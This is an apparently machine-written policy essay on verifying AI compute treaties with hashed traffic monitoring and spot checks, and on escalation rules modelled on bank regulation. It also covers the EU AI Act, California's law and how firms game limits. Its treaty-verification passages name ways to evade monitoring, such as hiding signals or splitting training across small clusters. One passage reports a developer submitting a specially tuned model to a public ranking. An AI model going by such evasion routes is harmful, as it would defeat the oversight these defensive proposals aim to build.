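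Monitoring devices sit on the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside world. They copy all the traffic and compute a hash of each piece, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Only the hashes go to the inspector. The owner keeps the data and a log of what the servers were doing. Later the inspector picks hashes at random, and the owner has to load the matching data onto computers in a sealed room inside the data centre. The owner, the inspector and a third party each supply some of these computers, which repeat the calculation and compare results. If everything matches, the inspector learns nothing more. An owner who has changed or deleted the data fails the check.

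The mathematics of sampling is favourable. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *n* random checks find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,000 checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, whatever the size of the data centre. But a small fraction of a large data centre can still be dangerous. One thousandth of 100,000 H100 chips is 100 chips, which could reach the 10²⁴ operations banned in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in just under four months. If the share of false records matches the share of work that is hidden, an inspector who makes 3,000 checks a month will probably catch the hidden run in its first month. An inspector who makes 300 a month has a 68 per cent chance of catching it before it finishes.

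A cheat might also leave no false record, because the monitored cables carry prompts and answers, while most of the traffic in a training run stays between servers. To monitor training, Cankaya's devices would have to go around a whole cluster or on its much faster internal connections, and nobody has yet shown that the second option works at realistic cost. The inspector could also fill the servers' memory with random data, leaving no room for a hidden program, and then test whether the data is still there. That would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a few hundred chips, and hours for their drives.

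Cankaya wants installation to take weeks or months, but no working system has demonstrated this. Nobody has yet built the hard-wired filter that would stop the owner from hiding messages in network traffic, mass-produced the shielding against secret radio or power-line signals, or shown that a timing test can tell one server's memory from another's. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for the monitoring devices, but engineers still have to build it and try to break it.

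Cryptography could eventually replace the sealed room. With a zero-knowledge proof, the owner can show that a calculation was correct without revealing the data. Cankaya cites a system that needs 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 3,000 proofs would take one chip four weeks, or 28 chips one day, which is affordable. But the largest models have many more parameters, and the method does not yet reproduce their arithmetic exactly.

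Detection time also depends on people. When a check fails, the cause may be cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit in memory. The two governments need an agreed procedure for finding out which, but Cankaya doesn't specify one. This step counts toward the detection time in the inequality, and it could easily take longer than all the computing. The dispute over the Russian missile lasted years, even though the missile was a physical object with a known designation.

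The system also covers only the data centres that take part. In a comment on the forum version, *A System Overview for Near Term Low Trust AI Compute*, a reader warns that strict monitoring gives developers a reason to move serious work elsewhere. To find hidden clusters, Scher and colleagues rely on older methods, including interviews, whistleblowers, sting operations and tracking of smuggled chips. A data centre needs many workers, including cooling technicians, and any of them might talk. Given how Iran's enrichment plant came to light, relying on this is probably more promising than it sounds, but nobody can say how many months detection would take.

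### Inspections that need no accuser

Treaties often let one country demand an inspection of another, but countries rarely do so. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) study 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties and say that nobody demands an inspection when the suspect has a powerful protector. They propose a new AI inspectorate that would not have to wait for an accusation. It would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with any data companies volunteer. An unusual pattern of computing would automatically trigger an inspection.

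This could save the months that governments spend deciding whether to accuse someone. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues do not say what would count as unusual or how quickly inspectors would arrive, and they leave calibrating the triggers to later work. Nobody has built the network. It would miss hidden work that looked like ordinary commercial use, and any site whose electricity and chips did not appear in the data.

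Calibrating the trigger is hard because reducing false alarms slows detection. Suppose the inspectorate tests 1,000 sites every week and accepts a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the usual ceiling in the IAEA's statistical tests. It would then have 2,600 false alarms a year. For comparison, the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities of all kinds a year. To get down to 100 false alarms, the inspectorate has to raise the trigger until an innocent site sets it off only 0.19 per cent of the time. If a secret training run raises a site's weekly reading by two standard deviations, and the readings are independent, the lower trigger has a 90 per cent chance of detecting it within three weeks, while the higher one needs twelve weeks to reach the same probability. The choice of trigger alone could therefore use up the three months allowed for detection in the nine-month example.

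### How AI differs from nuclear material

Inspectors can discover a theft of plutonium by weighing what remains in the store, but copying an AI model leaves the original untouched and takes little time. Daley concludes that finding a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Governments must therefore detect the run and respond before it ends, even if harm would come much later. If the run takes three months, governments that need three months to detect it and another three to respond will take twice as long as they have. A violator with twice as many chips could also finish in about half the time. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training and consequences agreed in advance.

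Developers can also divide the work among sites that are each too small to attract attention. A thousand clusters of 16 H100 chips, the largest size the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, would pass the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about a week if they worked together at a tenth of full efficiency. The chips would cost around $500 million at 2025 prices, so the purchase might be easier to notice than any of the sites. Tracking chips from the factory onwards is AI's closest equivalent to weighing plutonium, but it works less well for chips that smugglers and ordinary buyers already have.

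Data centres are also harder to open to inspectors than missile silos. A silo is visible from space and has one purpose, but the same cluster may serve medical research, commercial customers and the military. Records that show whether a training run stayed below a limit may also reveal how a company works or how fast a country could expand its computing power. Daley argues that better analysis makes this worse, because an inspector with good AI can infer more from the same data. The inspected country then restricts access, and its rival grows more suspicious and demands more, so a technical improvement can make agreement less likely. Cankaya's hashes are meant to avoid this cycle, and their success depends largely on whether both governments trust them.

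Monitoring computing power cannot detect improvements in algorithms. If computing power doubles every nine months and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, their product grows 2.75-fold in six months. The limit in the worked example then has to be at 36 per cent of the harmful level instead of 63. If algorithms become nine times as efficient each year, it has to be at 21 per cent. Cankaya considers totals of computing power insufficient even for catching secret development, so the system is designed to identify individual pieces of work. It could show that a developer was running experiments, but researchers may need very few experiments to find an important improvement. Embedded evaluators like those Amodei proposes might hear about such a discovery early, but only at companies that let them in.

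## Responding when a limit is reached

Inspectors noticed almost at once when Iran began to exceed its enrichment limits in 2019, but the United Nations took six years to reimpose its sanctions. An escalation rule is meant to prevent such delays by fixing in advance which interventions follow a breach and making them stronger as the situation gets worse. American bank regulators have had such a rule for more than thirty years, and hundreds of banks have broken its limits, so there is a lot of evidence about how well it works.

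### Capital as a margin for losses

A bank's capital is the value of its assets minus its debts, most of which are deposits. When borrowers default, the losses reduce capital first, and the bank can still repay its depositors while some capital is left. Regulators can therefore require a bank to keep capital above a minimum share of its assets and leave most other business decisions, such as its choice of customers and products, to the bank. Banks that meet the requirement are inside the safe region. Harm begins when capital reaches zero, so the required minimum is also the margin between the edge of the safe region and harm.

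In the United States, much of the loss beyond that point falls on the deposit insurance fund, which banks pay into and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) manages. CRS's *Federal Deposit Insurance for Banks and Credit Unions* explains that the insurance covers accounts up to a set limit and may also prevent runs, in which customers who have lost confidence in a bank rush to withdraw their money.

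Suppose a bank has $700 million in business loans and $300 million in cash and US government bonds. It owes depositors $925 million, which leaves $75 million of capital. Regulators weight assets by risk, counting these loans in full and the cash and bonds as zero, so the bank's capital is 10.7 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. The table shows how the bank's capital falls as its loans go bad, using the names that American law gives to each level of capital.

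| Total losses ($ million) | Capital left ($ million) | Capital as share of risk-weighted assets | Capital as share of all assets | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 10.7% | 7.5% | Well capitalised |
| 15 | 60 | 8.8% | 6.1% | Adequately capitalised |
| 25 | 50 | 7.4% | 5.1% | Undercapitalised |
| 40 | 35 | 5.3% | 3.6% | Significantly undercapitalised |
| 60 | 15 | 2.3% | 1.6% | Critically undercapitalised |
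| 80 | −5 | below zero | below zero | Insolvent |

A loss of $25 million is only 2.5 per cent of the bank's assets but a third of its capital. To get back to the minimum of 8 per cent, the bank can raise $4 million from investors or sell $50 million of loans at book value, and the regulator accepts either. But if many banks sell loans at the same time, prices fall and all of them lose more capital, so a response that helps one bank can push others towards the minimum.

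### From the first warning to closure

Congress created the escalation rule, called prompt corrective action, in 1991. During the banking crisis of the preceding decade, regulators had often let failing banks stay open in the hope that they would recover. As of June 2026, OCC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), the regulation for national banks, sorted them into five tiers.

| Tier | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage ratio |
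|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | below 8% | below 6% | below 4.5% | below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | below 6% | below 4% | below 3% | below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | – | – | – | tangible equity of 2% of all assets or less |

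The first three columns of numbers show capital as a share of risk-weighted assets, each using a different definition of capital. The narrowest is common equity, which is mainly ordinary shares and retained profits. The leverage ratio compares tier 1 capital with all assets, whatever their risk. A bank must pass every test to be in one of the top two tiers. The largest banks must also pass a second leverage test, with a minimum of 3 per cent.

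The statute, reproduced in govinfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, sets duties for each tier, and the duties of higher tiers still apply at lower ones.

| Tier | What the bank must do | What the regulator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Pay no dividend or management fee that would leave it undercapitalised | – |
| Undercapitalised | Submit a plan to restore its capital, generally within 45 days; stop growing; make no acquisitions and open no branches or new lines of business without approval | Monitor the bank closely and generally decide on the plan within 60 days |
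| Significantly undercapitalised | Pay senior executives no bonus or rise without approval | Take at least one stronger measure, such as making the bank sell shares, merge, shrink or dismiss managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | Get the FDIC's approval for unusual transactions; stop payments on its lowest-ranking debt after 60 days | Appoint a receiver within 90 days, or document why another step would be better |

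The regulator has little discretion over the bank's duties, which start automatically when the bank has notice of its tier, usually on the date its quarterly report is due. The regulator's own duties have more exceptions. For example, it must require a significantly undercapitalised bank to raise capital or merge, restrict the bank's dealings with affiliates, and cap the interest the bank pays on deposits, unless it determines that these steps would not help.

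A decision not to appoint a receiver lapses after 90 days unless the regulator makes a new one. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised, on average, during the quarter that starts 270 days after it reached that tier, the regulator must appoint a receiver. The exception is a bank that has positive net worth, rising or sustained profits, fewer bad loans and a plan that is working, and that the heads of both the regulator and the FDIC certify as viable.

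So the law leaves room for judgement, but it changes what happens if nobody acts. The bank stays frozen, and the regulator eventually breaks the law by keeping it open. If a bank's failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, an inspector general must publish a review of how the regulator supervised the bank.

The FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), a manual for its staff, allows them to issue an order to a bank without prior notice when necessary. The bank has 14 days to appeal, and the order normally stays in force while the FDIC considers the appeal.

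For AI, the most useful feature is probably the freeze on growth while the bank writes its plan. Suppose the gap between capability and safety grows by 2 points a month toward the earlier 10-point limit. If developers could carry on during the 105 days allowed for writing and reviewing a plan, the gap would grow by 7 points before braking began and by 4 more during it, passing the limit even if it started at zero. If braking started automatically, the gap would grow by only 4 points.

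### What happened in the financial crisis

Banks rarely failed in the years before 2007, so the crisis that followed was the rule's first serious test. In *Bank Regulation* (2011), Congress's audit office, the GAO, tracked the 569 banks that became undercapitalised between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, only 30 recovered, 270 failed, 46 dissolved at little or no cost to the insurance fund, and 223 were still in trouble at the end of the period.

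All 270 failures cost the fund money. The median loss was 27.7 per cent of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1 per cent for 25 banks that failed without becoming undercapitalised first. After allowing for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that the process reduced losses by 1 to 3 per cent of assets, but the difference was not statistically significant. The fund held $50.7 billion in early 2007 and had a deficit of $20.9 billion by the end of 2009.

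*Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve Offices of Inspector General, 2011) found that regulators had generally taken the steps the rule required and had promptly closed all 117 critically undercapitalised banks in the review. It also compared the losses with those of the previous crisis.

| | 1980 to 1994 | 2006 to 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Median capital one quarter before failure, as share of assets | −1.03% | 1.76% |
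| Loss to the fund, all failures, as share of assets | 20.6% | 25.0% |
| Loss to the fund, commercial banks | 11.4% | 25.1% |
| Loss to the fund, savings institutions | 25.4% | 24.9% |

Regulators closed banks earlier than before, while the banks still had some capital on their books, but the deposit insurance fund lost more. Some economists had expected the reform to cut loss rates dramatically or even to zero. The inspectors general estimated the cost of 325 failures at $82.4 billion, though the FDIC warned that recoveries over the following five to ten years could change the figure. A few months earlier, GAO had estimated almost $60 billion.

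Balla, Mazur and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Small Bank Failures and FDIC Losses*, found that losses on failed small banks were higher after the reform than before it, and that neither the size of the economic shocks nor the amount of commercial property lending explained the difference.

The main problem was that reported capital lags behind actual losses. A bank has some choice about when to write down a bad loan, and until it does, its capital looks unchanged. If the bank in the example had lost $80 million but reported only half of it, its books would have shown $35 million of capital, placing it a full tier above the lowest when it was already insolvent. Balla and colleagues found that interest booked as income but not yet received predicted both failures and larger losses, though banks have some discretion over that figure too.

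Failed banks' assets were often worth far less than their books showed. When outside advisers valued the assets of 190 failed banks, the median discount from book value was 36 per cent. These valuations assumed an immediate sale in a depressed market, so they somewhat exaggerate the gap. But to avoid a loss of 27.7 per cent on a bank with 2 per cent of capital left, regulators would have had to close it when its reported capital was about 30 per cent, and hardly any bank has that much to begin with. A moderately higher threshold would therefore have done little for a bank with such inaccurate accounts.

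Other signs gave more warning. GAO found that bad loans, low earnings, too few assets that a bank could sell quickly, and heavy lending to a single sector all helped to predict failure one to two years ahead. It advised regulators to consider using some of these as triggers too. According to a later GAO update, regulators raised the capital thresholds in 2013 but had added no other triggers by June 2015. The OCC's tiers are still based on capital alone, although it can treat a bank as if it were one tier lower because of unsafe practices.

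The same 1991 law gave regulators a more flexible power, to demand a correction plan from a bank that had enough capital but was badly run. They seldom used it. Between January 2006 and March 2010, the OCC asked 21 banks for such plans, and the other regulators used the power even less. Regulators told the inspectors general that they preferred other orders that were equally effective. They issued many of these, but usually after a bank's finances had begun to decline. Examiners said it was hard to persuade managers, or their own superiors, that a profitable bank had a problem. An AI regulator would face the same difficulty with a developer whose models were selling well and had not yet harmed anyone.

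The evaluations probably understate the rule's benefits, because most of their evidence comes from banks that had already crossed the limit. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the limit. The Richmond Fed concluded that higher capital had offset some of the danger from increased property lending, although it did not contain the FDIC's losses. The rule may have kept many banks inside the safe region while doing little for those that left it.

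### Silicon Valley Bank

Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March 2023, although it had never reached the first step of the rule. At the end of 2022, its parent company reported common equity of 12 per cent of risk-weighted assets, almost twice the 6.5 per cent required for the top tier.

The bank had taken in large deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term government-backed bonds. These bonds carry almost no risk of default, so they have little or no weight in the capital ratios. But their market value falls when interest rates rise, as rates did sharply in 2022. By the end of that year, the bonds the bank planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than it had paid for them, nearly as much as the parent company's equity of about $16 billion.

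Accounting rules allowed the bank to ignore this loss because the bonds would pay out in full if it held them to maturity. If it had deducted the whole loss, before tax, its equity would have been less than 1 per cent of its roughly $210 billion of assets, well below the 2 per cent threshold for the lowest tier. Leaving out the loss made sense only if depositors kept their money in the bank while it waited. More than 90 per cent of the deposits were above the insurance limit, so their owners had a strong reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble.

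On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of all deposits, and asked for another $100 billion the day after. The government protected every depositor, and the FDIC first estimated the cost to its deposit insurance fund at about $20 billion.

A better capital ratio would have shown the danger months earlier, but no version of the procedure could have dealt with the run, because it gives a bank 45 days to write a plan and customers can empty the bank in two. Supervisors had seen some of the weaknesses. The Federal Reserve's own review counted 31 open warnings to the bank, about three times as many as its peers had, but none led automatically to a stronger step.

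### Sterling in 1992

Britain's attempt to keep the pound inside a band failed even though everyone could always see the exchange rate. Britain joined the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in October 1990 and agreed to keep the pound within 6 per cent of 2.95 German marks, which put the floor at about 2.78. To keep the pound above that floor, the Bank of England could buy pounds with its foreign currency, and the government could raise interest rates to make pounds more attractive.

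On 16 September 1992 the Bank of England spent billions buying pounds to keep the currency above its floor in the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, while the government raised its interest rate from 10 to 12 per cent and announced a further rise to 15. Speculators kept selling, and that evening Britain suspended its membership of the mechanism. Within weeks the pound was about a tenth below the old floor. The Treasury later estimated the cost at £3.3 billion.

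The Bank could borrow more marks, but it would have had to repay them. Higher interest rates were also a much weaker deterrent than they looked. A speculator could borrow pounds, sell them for marks and buy them back more cheaply if the band broke. At 12 per cent a year, borrowing for a week costs about 0.23 per cent. If speculators expected the pound to fall by 10 per cent after a break, the bet was worth making once the chance of a break that week exceeded 2.3 per cent. At 15 per cent interest, the chance had to exceed 2.9 per cent. To deter someone who put the chance at one in five, the rate would have had to be about 104 per cent. (These figures ignore the interest that speculators earned on their marks, which made the bet even better.)

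Britain was in a recession, and many households had mortgages whose payments rose with interest rates. Speculators could see that the government would not keep rates at 15 per cent for long, let alone 104. Sweden's central bank raised one of its rates to 500 per cent on the same day, but still had to give up its fixed exchange rate in November.

A regulator whose only response is to shut down an AI model could find that the developer doesn't believe the threat. If hospitals, banks and ministries depend on the model, a shutdown would hurt them too, and the developer would know that. The threat would be least believable for the most widely used models. Smaller steps, such as a freeze on expansion, harm the public less, so a regulator is more likely to carry them out.

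### Europe's AI Act and California's law

A bank rule needs a measure (such as a capital ratio), a stated level that triggers a response, and the response itself. The AI rules of 2025 and 2026 have measures and triggers, but the responses they require are mostly paperwork.

The European Union's AI Act grants the strongest powers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission can also designate models below that level. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that one will. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

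These duties have applied since August 2025, although models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the race model discussed earlier, fines proportional to sales can easily be too small.

The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But it doesn't have to do so at any level of danger, and it may start with a dialogue, during which the developer can carry on. Bank regulators seldom used their more flexible power, so it would be unwise to count on the Commission acting early. Its power to withdraw a model also covers only the European market. A developer could pull its model out of Europe and keep training it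 and using it for its own research elsewhere.

The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 that contains something closer to an escalation rule. Companies that sign it define levels of risk, allow a safety margin, and agree to keep developing or supplying a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The weakness is that each company judges its own model.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must publish a framework describing how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. All covered developers must publish a report with each new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are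 in immediate danger.

The law is mainly about disclosure, and nobody can use it to order a developer to stop, but it gives some force to a company's own thresholds. If a large developer breaks its published framework, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For the smallest developer that counts as large, this is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. A company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it could drop a promise to pause without breaking the law.

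California's law may not last, because the White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws. The proposal had not become law as of July, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy documents.

### The White House accord

The federal government relies on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

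The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the five deadlines that came out of the meeting. SpaceX, which owns xAI, appears in the article in xAI's place.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
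| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Say which technical safety controls it plans to introduce, and when |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check whether it is complying |

The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. METR's assessment of Anthropic took twelve weeks, and an auditor who started on 31 December and worked at the same pace would report in late March. The accord also does not yet set a limit on risk at which a company must act, or any consequence if an audit goes badly.

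A voluntary federal framework for reviewing frontier AI systems may specify what happens when a limit is reached, but outsiders cannot check. The framework grew out of an executive order of 2 June and gives the government priority access to the systems. It was still unpublished on 9 September, when a coalition letter from the advocacy group ARI (2026) asked the president to release it.

| | Measure | Trigger | Response | Power to stop a developer |
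|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank rule | Capital ratios | Five tiers | Growth freeze, then stronger steps, then closure | Yes, and a duty to use it |
| EU AI Act | Training compute, or the Commission's own assessment | 10²⁵ FLOP or designation | Testing, risk reduction and reporting; fines | The Commission can remove a model from the EU market |
| California's law | Training compute and revenue | 10²⁶ FLOP; $500 million for the heaviest duties | Publication and reporting; penalties | None |
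| White House accord | Left to the companies | None | Audits and board review | None |

None of the three AI regimes has an escalation rule that binds a government. If a model crossed a dangerous threshold, the Commission could choose to act in Europe, while in the United States the developer's own managers and board would normally decide whether to stop.

The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A binding version modeled on bank regulation could freeze the computing power a developer uses for AI research as soon as the developer failed an audit, and keep it frozen until the auditor confirmed the problem was fixed. Auditors would have to agree on what counts as failing, and they have no equivalent of a bank's capital ratio. Even a precise ratio can leave out the risk that matters, as it did at Silicon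 Valley Bank.

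## How firms behave close to a limit

A limit gives firms a reason to change the number it applies to, and they can often do that without reducing the danger the number is meant to measure. In theory, a sliding fine keeps a race between firms just below the boundary. Banks close to a limit have shrunk their balance sheets for a few days, lowered their own estimates of risk, cut lending to protect their reserves, and lost business to lenders the rules don't cover. AI limits are too new for similar studies, so most of the evidence comes from finance.

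### Smaller on 31 December

The largest banks must hold extra capital because their failure could damage the whole financial system. Regulators score each bank on 13 indicators and sort the scores into broad bands. Moving up a band raises the requirement by 0.5 to 1 per cent of risk-weighted assets. The scores use year-end figures, so a bank just above a threshold can save a lot of capital by shrinking briefly in late December, a practice known as window dressing.

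Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, followed 70 large banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to 2022, comparing banks close to a threshold with banks further away. The two groups behaved similarly until the rule took effect in 2016. Afterwards, the banks near a threshold cut their derivatives contracts significantly more at the end of the year. Naylor and colleagues attribute reductions of about €30 trillion in the contracts' face value to the rule, around half of the total year-end fall, even though these contracts make up only 6.67 per cent of a bank's score. They found weaker evidence of the same behaviour in repos, which are short-term loans secured by bonds or other securities.

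Window dressing also changes which banks have to hold the extra capital. An earlier study of European banks, which Naylor and colleagues cite, estimated that window dressing lowered the capital requirements of up to 13 banks between 2014 and 2020, and that three of them avoided the list of systemically important banks.

AI developers face a similar step at the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A model trained with 1 per cent less compute is almost as capable but is exempt from the duties for systemic risk, unless the Commission designates it anyway. There is no documented case of a developer shrinking a training run for this reason, but Nvidia did something similar with chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Within weeks Nvidia was selling the A800, a version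 of its A100 that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second and was otherwise nearly the same. The US government dropped the data-speed test a year later.

Developers have also submitted a different version of a model for testing than the one they released. In April 2025 Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a popular public ranking, where it came second. The downloadable version later ranked far lower. Meta wanted publicity and wasn't trying to stay below a legal limit, but a developer could also submit a specially tuned version for a safety test.

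### Different risks for the same loan

Large banks may use their own models to estimate how likely a borrower is to default, and a lower estimate reduces the capital they need. Several banks often share one large loan, so Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, could check these estimates by comparing what different banks reported for the same borrower at the same time. Their data covered 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013.

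Banks with less capital reported lower risks. Estimates of the probability of default differed by as much as one percentage point, when the median estimate was only 0.7 per cent. Such differences could raise the capital ratio for a typical loan portfolio by as much as a third. The bank in the earlier example, whose ratio had fallen to 7.4 per cent after losses of $25 million, could have reported almost 10 per cent without raising any capital.

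Plosser and Santos think optimism is unlikely to fully explain weak banks' lower estimates, because the pattern persisted when they compared each bank with itself over time. It was also stronger for large loans and for private companies, about which outsiders know less. The weak banks' estimates also explained the loans' interest rates less well, so they seem to have contained less information.

But disagreement alone doesn't prove bias. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared nine large American banks in the same way. The banks' default estimates differed substantially, but only a few banks consistently estimated high or low.

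AI developers have at least as much room for judgement, because they assess their own models and have no standard unit of risk. The closest documented case is the dispute over whether Anthropic's public report understated its speed-up from AI, but nothing in it shows that the company lowered its estimate to stay under the threshold. A regulator could copy Plosser and Santos's method by having several developers assess the same model. This is feasible, since OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models in 2025, but rivals might be tempted to exaggerate the risks of each other's models.

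### Reserves that banks would not use

After the 2008 crisis, regulators added capital buffers on top of banks' minimum requirements. A bank may use its buffer in bad times, but it then has to limit dividends and bonuses until it has rebuilt the buffer. When the pandemic began in March 2020, the Federal Reserve publicly encouraged banks to use their buffers to keep lending.

American banks did not use their capital buffers. Berrospide, Gupta and Seay, in *The Usability of Bank Capital Buffers and Credit Supply Shocks at SMEs*, used confidential data on individual loans to compare banks that entered the pandemic close to their buffers with banks that had more room. To separate the banks' decisions from the borrowers' needs, they compared lending to firms of similar size in the same industry and county. Annual growth in loan commitments to small and medium-sized firms fell by 10 percentage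 points more at the banks close to their buffers. These banks often declined to renew smaller firms' credit lines that happened to expire during the pandemic, but did not do the same to their large clients.

Avezum, Oliveira and Serra (2023), in *To use or not to use?*, found a similar pattern in Portugal, where banks with more capital above the requirements lent more after the shock. Government loan guarantees reduced the difference. The Basel Committee's *Buffer usability and cyclicality in the Basel framework* (2022) reviews studies from several countries. Its conclusions are more cautious, partly because government support makes the banks' own behaviour hard to isolate. It lists reasons a bank might hesitate to use its buffer: it doesn't know how large its losses will be, it wants to keep paying dividends, and investors may take a used buffer as a sign of weakness.

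A regulator guarding a safe region usually wants firms to stay well inside the boundary. But in 2020, banks' reluctance to use their capital buffers made it harder for small businesses to borrow. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it set aside a reserve for emergencies, such as extra computing power for a model that defends hospitals against a cyberattack, and developers were afraid to use it. No AI rule contains such a reserve yet, so this hasn't been tested. The Basel Committee found that lowering capital requirements supported lending during the pandemic. Openly changing a limit may therefore work better than inviting firms to cross it, though it also gives them a reason to lobby for changes.

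### Lending outside the rules

Business can also move to firms that the limit does not cover. In the American mortgage market, much of it went to shadow banks, lenders that do not take deposits and face lighter regulation. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2017), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, found that traditional banks retreated most where regulation constrained them most, and that shadow banks filled part of the gap. Using a model of the market, they estimate that regulation accounts for roughly 60 per cent of the shadow banks' growth and technology for 30 per cent.

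Something similar happened after American regulators issued guidance in 2013 to discourage the riskiest loans to companies that already had a lot of debt. The OCC (2025) now calls the guidance "overly restrictive" and blames it for pushing such lending "outside of the regulatory perimeter". The OCC isn't neutral, because it wants looser rules, but earlier research by Sooji Kim, Matthew Plosser and João Santos supports the claim. They also found that the new lenders borrowed more from banks, so some of the risk may have returned to the banks.

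AI developers can move work to another country. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on Nvidia chips they could not easily get at home. Developers can also keep a model inside the company when the rules apply only to release, though there is no documented case of one doing this to avoid a rule. California's law partly covers internal use by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risk it poses.

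### Four days of China's circuit breaker

A limit could do more harm by making people rush towards it than by encouraging window dressing. China's stock exchanges started using a circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large companies, moved 5 per cent from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 per cent.

The index fell 5 per cent early that afternoon, triggering a halt. About six minutes after trading resumed, the loss reached 7 per cent. On 7 January the first halt came 13 minutes after the opening, and the market closed for the day within about two minutes of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

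Economists call the suspected cause a magnet effect. Investors who plan to sell later in the day risk finding the market closed, so they have a reason to sell immediately, and each sale brings the closure nearer. Buyers also had a reason to stay away, because Chinese rules did not let them resell shares on the day they bought them. Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues have shown in a model that a circuit breaker can make the market more likely to reach the threshold that triggers it. When China's regulator suspended the rule, it said there had been a magnet effect, with some investors selling early as the threshold approached. Kin Ming Wong, Xiao Wei Kong and Min Li reached a similar conclusion from high-frequency data.

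The speed of the falls is weaker evidence of a magnet effect than it looks. Suppose that prices move at random with a standard deviation of 4 per cent over a four-hour trading day, which would be very turbulent. The chance of losing another 2 percentage points within six minutes is then about 0.2 per cent. But news and sell orders kept arriving during the 15-minute halt. If the halt is counted as trading time, the chance rises to about 9 per cent for the first day and 6 per cent for the second. Investors also had other reasons to sell, including a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders. When the circuit breaker was no longer in place, the index fell by 5 per cent on 11 January and 6 per cent on 26 January, but did not reach 7 per cent on either day. This is consistent with a magnet effect, but there are too few days to prove one.

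Studies of other markets often find no such magnet effect. Henk Berkman and Onno Steenbeek compared futures on the same Japanese share index in Osaka, which had strict price limits, and Singapore, which had looser ones. Prices in Osaka were not drawn towards the limit. Marcelle Arak and Richard Cook found no magnet effect in American Treasury bond futures, and David Abad and Roberto Pascual found none in Spain, where reaching a limit leads to a short auction. An industry review of the four American trading halts in March 2020 found no significant magnet effect. In Taiwan, by contrast, prices sped up near the limits, mainly when they were rising.

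The details of the rules probably explain some of these differences. A Spanish trader lost a few minutes, and one in Osaka could trade in Singapore instead, but in China the second halt kept everyone from trading until the next day. The American thresholds are at 7, 13 and 20 per cent, so a market that reopens after the first halt is still 6 points from the second. None of the American halts in March 2020 led to a second one on the same day.

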